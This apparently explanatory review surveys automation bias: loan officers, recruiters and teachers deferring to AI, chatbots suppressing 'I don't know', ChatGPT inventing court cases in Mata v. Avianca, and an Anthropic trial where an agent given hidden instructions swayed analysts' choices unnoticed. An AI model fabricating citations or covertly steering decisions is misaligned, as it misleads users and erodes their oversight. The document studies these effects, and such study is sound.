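The professionals in that experiment couldn't avoid seeing what the AI had counted against an applicant. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Chan let participants choose what to see. Acting as loan officers, they divided a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. About 80% asked to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% asked for an explanation of them, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

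Participants who saw that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers overrode it more often. But those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the AI's ratings and less likely to look at its explanations. When the study drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about ten percentage points more often than people on neutral pay. The difference almost vanished when the explanation could reveal nothing about race or gender, so they were probably avoiding information about discrimination rather than just saving time. This differs from ordinary automation bias because they had a motive to avoid the explanation.

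A second experiment found a more innocent reason for neglecting explanations, which is that people fail to work out how useful they are. An AI had rated a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to know whether the gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the rating if the gap had caused it. Yet they offered 25.6% less than before. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when the experiment led them through the reasoning.

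### Do better tools make recruiters careless?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that buying a more accurate tool can lead to worse hiring decisions, even when recruiters behave reasonably. Suppose that checking an application always reveals the right decision, but that a recruiter finds it worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a right decision by more than 20 percentage points. If the tool is wrong 25% of the time, the recruiter checks every application and every decision is right. If the tool is wrong only 15% of the time, checking isn't worth the effort, so the recruiter accepts the tool's advice and 15% of decisions are wrong.

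To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a software job. The advertisement said the work was for a large organisation, but the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew which applicants were good enough. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They knew how accurate their tool was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

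| Tool | Followed its advice | Time per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% tool put in less effort than those with the 75% tool, but about as much as those with no tool. So the weaker tool made recruiters in the experiment more careful, but there is no clear evidence that the stronger one made them careless. The one-point difference in accuracy between the two tool groups could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker tool did better only on a score that also counted how confident they were, and that result was borderline statistically significant.

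Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more basic objection that the recruiters were too vigilant. The 85% tool would have scored 85% on its own, so their overrides lowered the score by 11 points.

The table allows a rough estimate of where those points went. If the figures are exact, recruiters rejected about half of the 85% tool's mistakes, which gained them 8 points, and about a fifth of its right answers, which lost them 18. Recruiters with the 75% tool would have rejected nearly all its mistakes and almost a third of its right answers, so the gain and loss cancelled out. They would have to be remarkably discerning for people who were right only 72% of the time by themselves, and small errors in the published figures would change the estimate. Still, it suggests that extra attention did help recruiters catch mistakes, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts. But the theory assumes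 that checking reveals the truth, and recruiters who must guess mathematical ability from a short CV will reject many right answers however hard they look.

Much of the weaker tool's benefit came from experienced recruiters. They kept overriding the almost perfect tool, so it raised their accuracy by only about 11 points, compared with 17 for the other recruiters. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more confident about the results on time and effort. He points out that the instructions gave different accuracy figures for the two tools but also said that one had performed "very well" and the other "well", so it is unclear whether recruiters responded to the accuracy or the praise.

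### Teachers and marks that are too low

Grading offers a cleaner test of whether people trust a machine more than a colleague, because a researcher can fix the right answer in advance. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. This mark was too harsh in half the scenarios, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the others, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

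The researchers measured what they call the grading fairness gap, the distance between a teacher's mark and the fair one. Despite its name, it doesn't measure a disparity between groups of pupils. If the fair mark is 8, a teacher who raises the harsh 5 to 7 leaves a gap of 1, and one who keeps the 5 leaves a gap of 3.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
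| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less under the AI label, which made the gap 0.30 points (22%) wider after adjustment for differences between teachers. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

Teachers could have worked out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, yet they left such large gaps even when the suggested mark came under a colleague's name. This suggests that the suggested mark influenced them strongly, and that the AI label added much less. But no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, and some teachers may have had their own views about what four right answers deserve.

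It is unclear why harsh AI marks should be harder to correct. Goulas and colleagues estimate that teachers' views of the grader's ability explain 73% of the effect and their views of its responsibility explain 47%. These shares overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. The explanation also fits awkwardly with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both scenarios. The teachers gave these views after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

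The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. It was small and not significant among the others. The groups' margins of error overlap, so this is only a hint that familiarity with technology might make people less critical. Years of teaching made no significant difference.

Harsh AI marks could matter most for the best students. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports a test of leading AI models, as available in April 2026, on more than 750 undergraduate essays. The models matched the degree class given by human markers only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. The researchers say that relying on AI would mean underestimating brilliance. If so, AI would tend to mark outstanding students too low, and the Greek experiment suggests that a human marker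 may be slower to raise a low mark from an AI than one from a colleague.

### Professionals, lay people and real decisions

| Experiment | Who decided | What depended on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 lay people | Nothing, as pay was fixed |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 hiring and banking professionals | A few euros for the professional and the applicant |
| Chan, first experiment | People acting as loan officers | A real $10,000 loan |
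| Dell'Acqua | 181 recruiters | A bonus of up to $20 |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Nothing, as the pupil was invented |

The lay people in Wilson's experiment followed the AI very closely, while the professionals in Gaudeul's hardly did. This difference can't be attributed to professional training, because no experiment here gave professionals and lay people the same task. Wilson's applicants were equally good, so participants had little reason to override the AI. Gaudeul's applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave the professionals reason to form their own view. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were also professionals, yet they followed the 85% tool three-quarters of the time.

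Fewer studies examine real decisions by firms, and their findings are more favourable to people. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on loan officers until 2020, then on AI alone, and has used both since mid-2023. The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then talks to the borrower online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

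The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with the profit they calculated for the same loans on the AI's terms. On average, the officers' changes increased profit. The gain was larger when officers' notes recorded information the AI couldn't easily get, such as family support or the story behind a lawsuit. It was smaller when officers came from the borrower's home town, lagged behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, or were working at peak hours or around a public holiday. In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the quantity. That reduced the harm from personal ties and sales pressure but worsened the effects of fatigue and distrust of the AI.

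Unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, these officers could ask the applicant questions. The recruiters and their tool both worked from background data about the applicant, so a recruiter who disagreed with the tool usually had no extra information. But the lending data cover only approved loans, so they leave out any profit the officers lost by turning down good borrowers. The lending study also measured profit and not fairness.

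Software can also collect information and leave the judgment to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 real applicants to be interviewed by a person, be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardised test. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts. Since the recruiters saw no AI verdict, the experiment did not test whether they would have deferred to one.

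An employer that shows recruiters a tool's verdict can't rely on them to notice a bias that isn't obvious in any single shortlist. But it can have them judge a random share of vacancies without the tool, then compare how often each group gets through with and without it. Wilson's experiment revealed the bias through this comparison, and a firm that fills thousands of posts makes enough decisions to do the same.

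## Everyday writing, search and legal drafting

People use spell-checkers, search engines and chatbots without training, and for so many small tasks that they rarely think of themselves as taking advice. Radiologists and loan officers, by contrast, know when they are using decision support, and many get some instruction in it. Users of everyday tools also get little feedback, since someone who sends a letter with a mistake may never hear about it. Yet these tools can affect serious decisions, because lawyers use the same chatbots and search boxes as everyone else.

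### Spell-checkers and good writers

Galletta, Durcikova and colleagues (2005), in *Does spell-checking software need a warning label?*, asked 65 university students to edit a business letter in Microsoft Word. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them and off for 28. The researchers classed students with verbal scores above the median on admission tests as stronger writers and those below it as weaker writers. The letter contained five errors that the checker underlined, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and five correct passages that it underlined as wrong.

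| What the checker did | Students without the checker | Students with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Underlined a real error | Stronger writers did much better | Both groups did better, and about equally well |
| Missed a real error | Stronger writers did much better | Stronger writers left about twice as many errors, and did no better than weaker ones |
| Underlined correct text | Both groups did about equally well | Both groups did worse |

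The checker removed the stronger writers' advantage by helping weaker writers fix the errors it underlined and by making stronger writers worse at finding the errors it missed. Galletta and colleagues suggest that the stronger writers stopped looking for mistakes and relied on the software to find them. The strongest readers in the British mammogram trial also lost most on the hard cases where their skill had made a difference.

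Wrong underlines need a different explanation, because they draw attention to the text. Students changed a correct sentence that had been underlined, perhaps because few people know grammar well enough to reject a program's suggestion. One change can also lead to another. Word underlined "regression" in "Multiple regression was run", and when the writer made it plural, Word underlined "was". Accepting both suggestions produced "Multiple regressions were run", which is grammatical but has a different meaning.

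The San Mateo Daily Journal reported early results from 33 of the students. Stronger writers averaged 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, while weaker writers averaged 12.3 without it and 17 with it. Both averages with the checker exceed the 15 planted items, so they probably include mistakes that students introduced themselves.

The checker was wrong about 10 of the 15 planted items, so the experiment can't show whether the checker would have improved an ordinary letter. But it was unreliable at the time. Galletta and colleagues cite an analysis in which Word 2003 found only 6 of the 20 most common grammar errors and suggested the wrong correction for two of those. Newer checkers miss less, but that gives writers less reason to reread their work.

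### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Chatbots answer almost any question, which may make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online. Participants were asked six questions about details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see an AI's answers. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

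In the first two experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for those who could ask the AI. The other three experiments also tested the effect of money by giving some participants 10 cents for each right answer, taking 10 cents for each wrong one, and doing neither when they declined. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines.

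| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third, AI on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, AI automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(The table uses the paper's numbering, in which the first two experiments are 1a and 1b.) Among people who were not paid for accuracy, 9.2% of answers were right with AI and 27.5% without it. So besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI led them to miss about two-thirds of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Some of that loss may come from the marking. "A car" counted as a right answer to the question about the vehicle, but the AI's more specific "Fiat 500" was presumably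 marked wrong, because the car was a Toyota.

In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment for accuracy, confidence averaged 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. If the ratings are treated as percentages, unpaid people without AI judged their accuracy well, since they were about 30% confident and right 28% of the time. Unpaid people with AI were about 76% confident but right 10% of the time.

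This overconfidence helps explain why payment did so little to bring back "I don't know" answers. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, and people with AI felt far surer than that. Based on the third experiment's figures, they would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question. Payment did make people somewhat more careful. In that experiment, they consulted the AI on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 and gave more right answers.

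Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make it fail. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the vehicle but often got the other answers right, so a person used to such models could reasonably expect a right answer. The experiments show how badly people do when an AI is wrong and sounds confident, but they can't show how often relying on one is a mistake. If people also stop answering "I don't know" when the advice is usually right, they will mostly benefit.

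### A little knowledge of AI

People who know more about AI might be better at judging when to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

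The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on two quiz questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or used AI applications. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

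These rates look low because they include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If the advice was right half the time, the AI would have disagreed with the person in about half the rounds. If people changed their answers only in those rounds, they followed the AI in about 40%, 50% and 32% of disagreements.

Following advice less often doesn't necessarily mean using it better. The stronger evidence comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among them, those with little background in AI were right only about half the time when they switched to the AI's answer, no better than chance. Those with the most background were right nearly 70% of the time when they switched.

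But few participants scored at the top of the scale, and only 25 got both quiz questions completely right. The score also gave more weight to having heard about AI or used it than to knowing how it works. The researchers didn't teach anyone about AI, so participants with more background in it may have differed in other ways too.

Other studies have found different relationships because they measured different things. RealKM's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their competence more. The Conversation's *Knowing Less About AI Makes People More Open to Having It* (2025) reports that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. Neither result contradicts Horowitz and Kahn's, because someone can be willing to use a tool and still reject much of its advice.

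### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and a judge must be able to find and read them. Language models sometimes invent decisions with believable names and reference numbers. In the first well-known example, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find several of the decisions that Mata's lawyers had cited. When Judge Kevin Castel ordered copies, Mata's lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had made up.

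Steven Schwartz, who used ChatGPT for the research, had practised law for 30 years. According to a press report on the Washington Courts website, he had learned about ChatGPT from his children and from articles but had never used it professionally before. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that his firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases and that he assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine".

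Inner City Press reports that Schwartz told the judge he had looked for one of the cases, failed to find it and cited it anyway, thinking that some cases could not be found on Google. He explained away evidence that the case might not exist, which is the strong form of automation bias. If ChatGPT had searched more widely than other databases, failing to find a case elsewhere would have meant little. His legal experience couldn't make up for not knowing that the tool could invent a case.

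In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000. He also ordered the lawyers to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

### How many cases, and who files them

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about invented citations and similar errors. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). But new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models, and he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

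The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the error, so it can't show how common such errors are. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) gives the abstract of a study that examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. Throughout that period, about 6% of citations were defective, with no jump after chatbots arrived. AI could still have added too few errors to detect. If one citation in every thousand were now an AI invention, the rate would rise only from 6% to 6.1%. An invented case is also worse than most human slips, because a reader can often find a real case despite a wrong page number.

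Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most people who file invented citations are representing themselves, but more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Half of the firms were solo practices, and another 40% had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms are very common in the United States, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless, though they do have fewer colleagues to check a draft.

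Only 34 of these cases named the AI tool. Eighteen involved ChatGPT, but some involved products made for lawyers, including six with Westlaw tools and three with Lexis tools. Such products search real legal documents before answering, but their answers can still contain fabrications. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33%.

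Some lawyers may have used AI without intending to. According to an extract in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the *Guardian* reported in November 2026 that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. People in the last "I don't know" experiment also received advice without asking for it.

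### How courts have responded

Courts have fined lawyers, reported them to their regulators and refused to consider their arguments. In a British immigration case listed by Charlotin, the tribunal referred a lawyer to a professional body over one invented decision and four misrepresented ones. A Canadian tribunal disregarded an argument based on a statute that didn't exist. Florida has changed its court rules to require verification in filings that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

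Judges disagree about whether to treat an error differently because AI produced it. Sobel, Liu and Park think they shouldn't, since AI and human errors can look identical. The opposing side wastes as much time looking for a nonexistent case whether AI or a person invented it. Ignoring the source also has a practical advantage, because the court doesn't have to establish that someone used AI.

### Why people skip an easy check

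Checking that a case exists is quick and can be free. Hicks describes a tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that takes a citation and opens the matching case. A version for developers can check every citation in a document against a collection of more than 18 million. People without legal training can use the basic tool too.

Lawyers skip this step partly because they didn't use to need it. A lawyer who found a decision in a library or database already knew that it existed. The usual risks were misreading it or failing to notice that a later court had overturned it. A chatbot can supply a citation without the decision, so lawyers now have to check that the decision exists.

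Each check also seems pointless when the tool is usually right. Suppose a chatbot invents one citation in 100, independently of the others, and a lawyer's brief contains 20. Each check has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, but the brief has about an 18% chance of containing at least one invented case. If the chatbot invents only one citation in 1,000, the risk per brief falls to about 2%. A lawyer could then file dozens of briefs without a problem and conclude that checking is a waste of time. In the cockpit experiments, people monitoring a machine that performed consistently became complacent for much the same reason.

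A heavy workload makes it more tempting to skip checking the sources an AI cites. Pfefferkorn points out that lawyers in small practices often have too many cases and too little support, which is also why AI appeals to them. Someone who uses a chatbot to save time on research may not want to spend that time reading everything it cites.

Lawyers whose AI errors are exposed don't always check their corrections properly. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawsuit in which one side pointed out invented quotations in the other's brief. The lawyers responsible admitted they had used AI without verifying its work. They filed a corrected version the next day, but they had only removed the quotation marks, leaving the false descriptions of the cases in place. Masnick reports that lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief containing fake cases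 with one that contained more of them.

The Delaware example also shows that looking up a citation isn't enough, because a real case may not support the argument, and finding that out means reading it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) explains that such misrepresentations are much harder to detect than a wrong authority, partly because lawyers often argue by analogy. Two passages can discuss the same legal rule and support different conclusions. Hicks adds that AI-written briefs sometimes concede points unnecessarily. Recognising that takes a lawyer who knows the case, so legal expertise matters far more here than in spotting invented citations.

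People who represent themselves are at a greater disadvantage because, like patients using a chatbot, they may be unable to judge whether a fluent answer applies to their situation. Many can't afford a lawyer, so without AI they may have no legal help. The database records only the failures, so it can't show how many people AI has helped to make a sound argument.

Courts could protect both groups from the simplest errors by automatically checking every citation when someone files a document. The filer could then correct an unmatched citation before the other side spends time looking for the case. But the software should report only that it couldn't find a match, because no collection includes every real case. It should also make clear that a match doesn't mean the case supports the argument, or people might take the match as a reason not to read the case.

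## AI agents in data analysis and programming

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a given goal by reading files, running programs and checking the results until it finishes or needs permission for the next step. A lawyer can check a chatbot's citation by looking up one case, but a programmer who asks an agent to repair software may get back changes to a dozen files without having seen how the agent arrived at them.

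Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has about four turns. On average, each prompt sets off about ten actions, and the agent writes 2,400 words per turn. Four prompts can therefore produce about 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words.

Users can check an agent when it asks permission to act and when it delivers the result, but it makes many important choices in between. In an analysis of farm data, one line of code may determine whether a large farm counts for more than a small one. A reviewer looking for mistakes will not flag that line, because the code works. A tool that only advises at least shows the user its recommendation.

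### A hidden coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The company tested this assumption in a randomised trial and published it in October 2026. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes how 50 practitioners of causal inference (the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences) analysed data with Claude Code and made a policy recommendation.

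The data came from an invented farming cooperative that sold advice to its members. Its board would extend the advice programme if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. Before they could produce an estimate, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the strongest honest case for that option, without inventing or hiding data, and to change its mind if the evidence clearly supported the other option.

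A Chinese press report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the results for each choice.

| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count more | 90% |
| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or their levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
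| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

Overall, participants took the agent's option 86% of the time. That figure overstates the agent's influence, because a coin toss decided which option it favoured, and about half of the choices would have matched even if participants had ignored it. Participants chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the other one, a difference of 72 percentage points. Unless some people chose an option because the agent opposed it, the choice depended on the agent's recommendation in about 72% of decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice either way, and half of those choices happened to match the recommendation.

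In 38 of the 200 decisions, the participant had chosen a side before the agent gave its recommendation. Participants switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. These rounded percentages are consistent with 12 switches in 20 disagreements and one in 18 agreements. With so few cases, the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is too large to attribute to chance. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two points in the plan, and the analyst accepted its recommendation.

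Such reversals were the minority. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. It therefore mostly settled questions on which people had not yet formed a view.

### From small choices to the recommendation

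A fifth coin toss decided whether the agent would favour extending the programme or ending it. When it favoured extending the programme, 54% of participants recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The registered analysis estimated the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069), meaning a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the agent had no influence. The researchers also tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That estimated effect was 23 points, but even less certain (p = 0.110).

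But by that stage, the earlier choices had largely decided the outcome. Each could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent was assigned on the four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. With at most 50 recommendations, that improvement amounts to about ten people, so it needs confirming in a new sample. If it holds up, an organisation that guards only the final decision leaves unguarded the earlier choices that largely determine it.

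Afterwards, participants explained each choice without being able to reread the conversation, and 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on every choice were about as confident as the rest (71 out of 100, against 73). Six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected a coin toss (Wright, 2026, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*).

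These answers are less damning than they look. Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, unlike the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. Also, people asked why they chose an option will tend to give their reason, not where they got it, and someone persuaded by a good argument can fairly call the conclusion their own. But a supervisor reading the answers would have seen little sign that an agent had been involved. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

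### Whether experience helped

Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far participants followed the agent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The trial was poorly suited to finding such differences because it had only 50 participants and 90% of them rated themselves proficient or expert, although nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience.

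The participants were also new to the subject. Wright points out that seasoned farmers or board members might have been less willing to take the agent's advice, and someone who has run a cooperative may well have a firm opinion on whether yield per hectare is the right measure. This objection is weaker for the comparison method, which is a statistical question. Participants had passed a test of causal inference, yet they sided with the agent on the method 82% of the time.

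The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, were influenced by the listed price as much as undergraduates were. The students admitted this, whereas the agents mostly said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

### Doubts about the trial

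The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Anyone who has seen early results can pick the analysis that suits them, so there is reason for caution about the borderline findings on the final recommendation. The late registration can hardly explain the main result, because even if the first 17 participants had followed the agent on every choice, the other 33 would have had to follow it about 79% of the time for the average to reach 86%.

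Anthropic sells the agent it tested, and the three researchers work for the company or belong to its fellowship programme. The company doesn't obviously gain by showing that its product sways experts without their noticing. It has a clearer commercial interest in another comparison, between the 50 participants and 11 people who did the same task without AI.

| | With Claude Code | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
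| People | 50 | 11 |
| Analyses with serious flaws | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |

新智元 reports that the assessors didn't know which analyses had used AI. If the two groups were alike and AI made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. But according to the same report, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have been less skilled or less interested in the task than the other group. The comparison justifies running a proper trial, but it doesn't measure how many errors the agent prevents.

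*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. More and more developers refused to take part because they would have to do some of the work without AI. The researchers think this made AI look less useful than it is, since the developers with the most to gain stayed away. Nobody knows which way self-selection skewed the results for Anthropic's 11.

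Another reason for doubt is that the agent was instructed to take a side. Ordinary agents are not, but they still tend to favor certain options. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In normal use, therefore, the advice would not vary from one analyst to the next as it did in the trial.

### When neither option is wrong

Overreliance, like the switch and hold rates, can be measured only against a right answer. The trial's four choices had no right answers, so an analyst who always agreed with the agent had made no error, and always rejecting it did not show better judgment. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the usual definitions of appropriate reliance require a known correct answer. They propose measuring influence instead, meaning how often the decision changes when the agent's preference changes.

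When two methods are equally good, letting an agent choose between them is no worse than tossing a coin. But when many people use the same agent, their choices are no longer independent. Suppose two analysts each make four choices between two options. If they work alone and pick either option half the time, they will match on all four about 6% of the time. If each instead follows a shared agent on 86% of choices, this rises to about 33%. A client who commissioned both analyses as a check might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation when much of it came from the agent.

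An agent's user can also bias its conclusions. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes an experiment in which three commercial agents tested whether investors could predict market returns. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew how strong the real pattern was in each of the 160 samples, some of which had none. They gave each agent the same data with either a neutral instruction or that instruction plus one sentence about earlier research. The table shows how often each agent concluded that returns were predictable.

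| Extra sentence | Opus | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing is very unlikely to work | 32% | 19% | 34% |
| None | 46% | 38% | 68% |
| Earlier research indicates a real signal | 61% | 59% | 87% |

The encouraging sentence also led to more positive conclusions when there was nothing to find. Here the data did have a right answer, so some of those conclusions were errors. An analyst who mentions what they expect to find may get that expectation back as a finding and treat it as a second opinion.

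### Knowing the subject or knowing how to code

The trial had too few people to measure the effect of expertise, but Anthropic's study of Claude Code use covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand from the transcripts, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. An accountant who can't program but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce would count as an expert.

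A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as software passing its tests. The figures below compare sessions of a similar kind and value.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

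Occupation mattered less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did 29% of the time. With partial successes included, the rates were 89% and 88%. Most of the benefit of expertise came from being competent, and mastery added little more.

The ratings may exaggerate the link between expertise and success, because both were judged from the same transcript. Users have fewer chances to look confused when a session goes smoothly. Success also meant that users got what they wanted, even if the analysis was unsound. Participants in the judgment-call trial who accepted the agent's weighting and finished the report would presumably have counted as successes.

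Anthropic also found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). A choice that looks like a detail of execution, such as how to weight farms, can still decide the answer. Experts also had more to check, because each of their prompts set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

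### Permission requests and code review

Agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users approve one request after another and stop paying close attention. Their account is descriptive and gives no approval rate.

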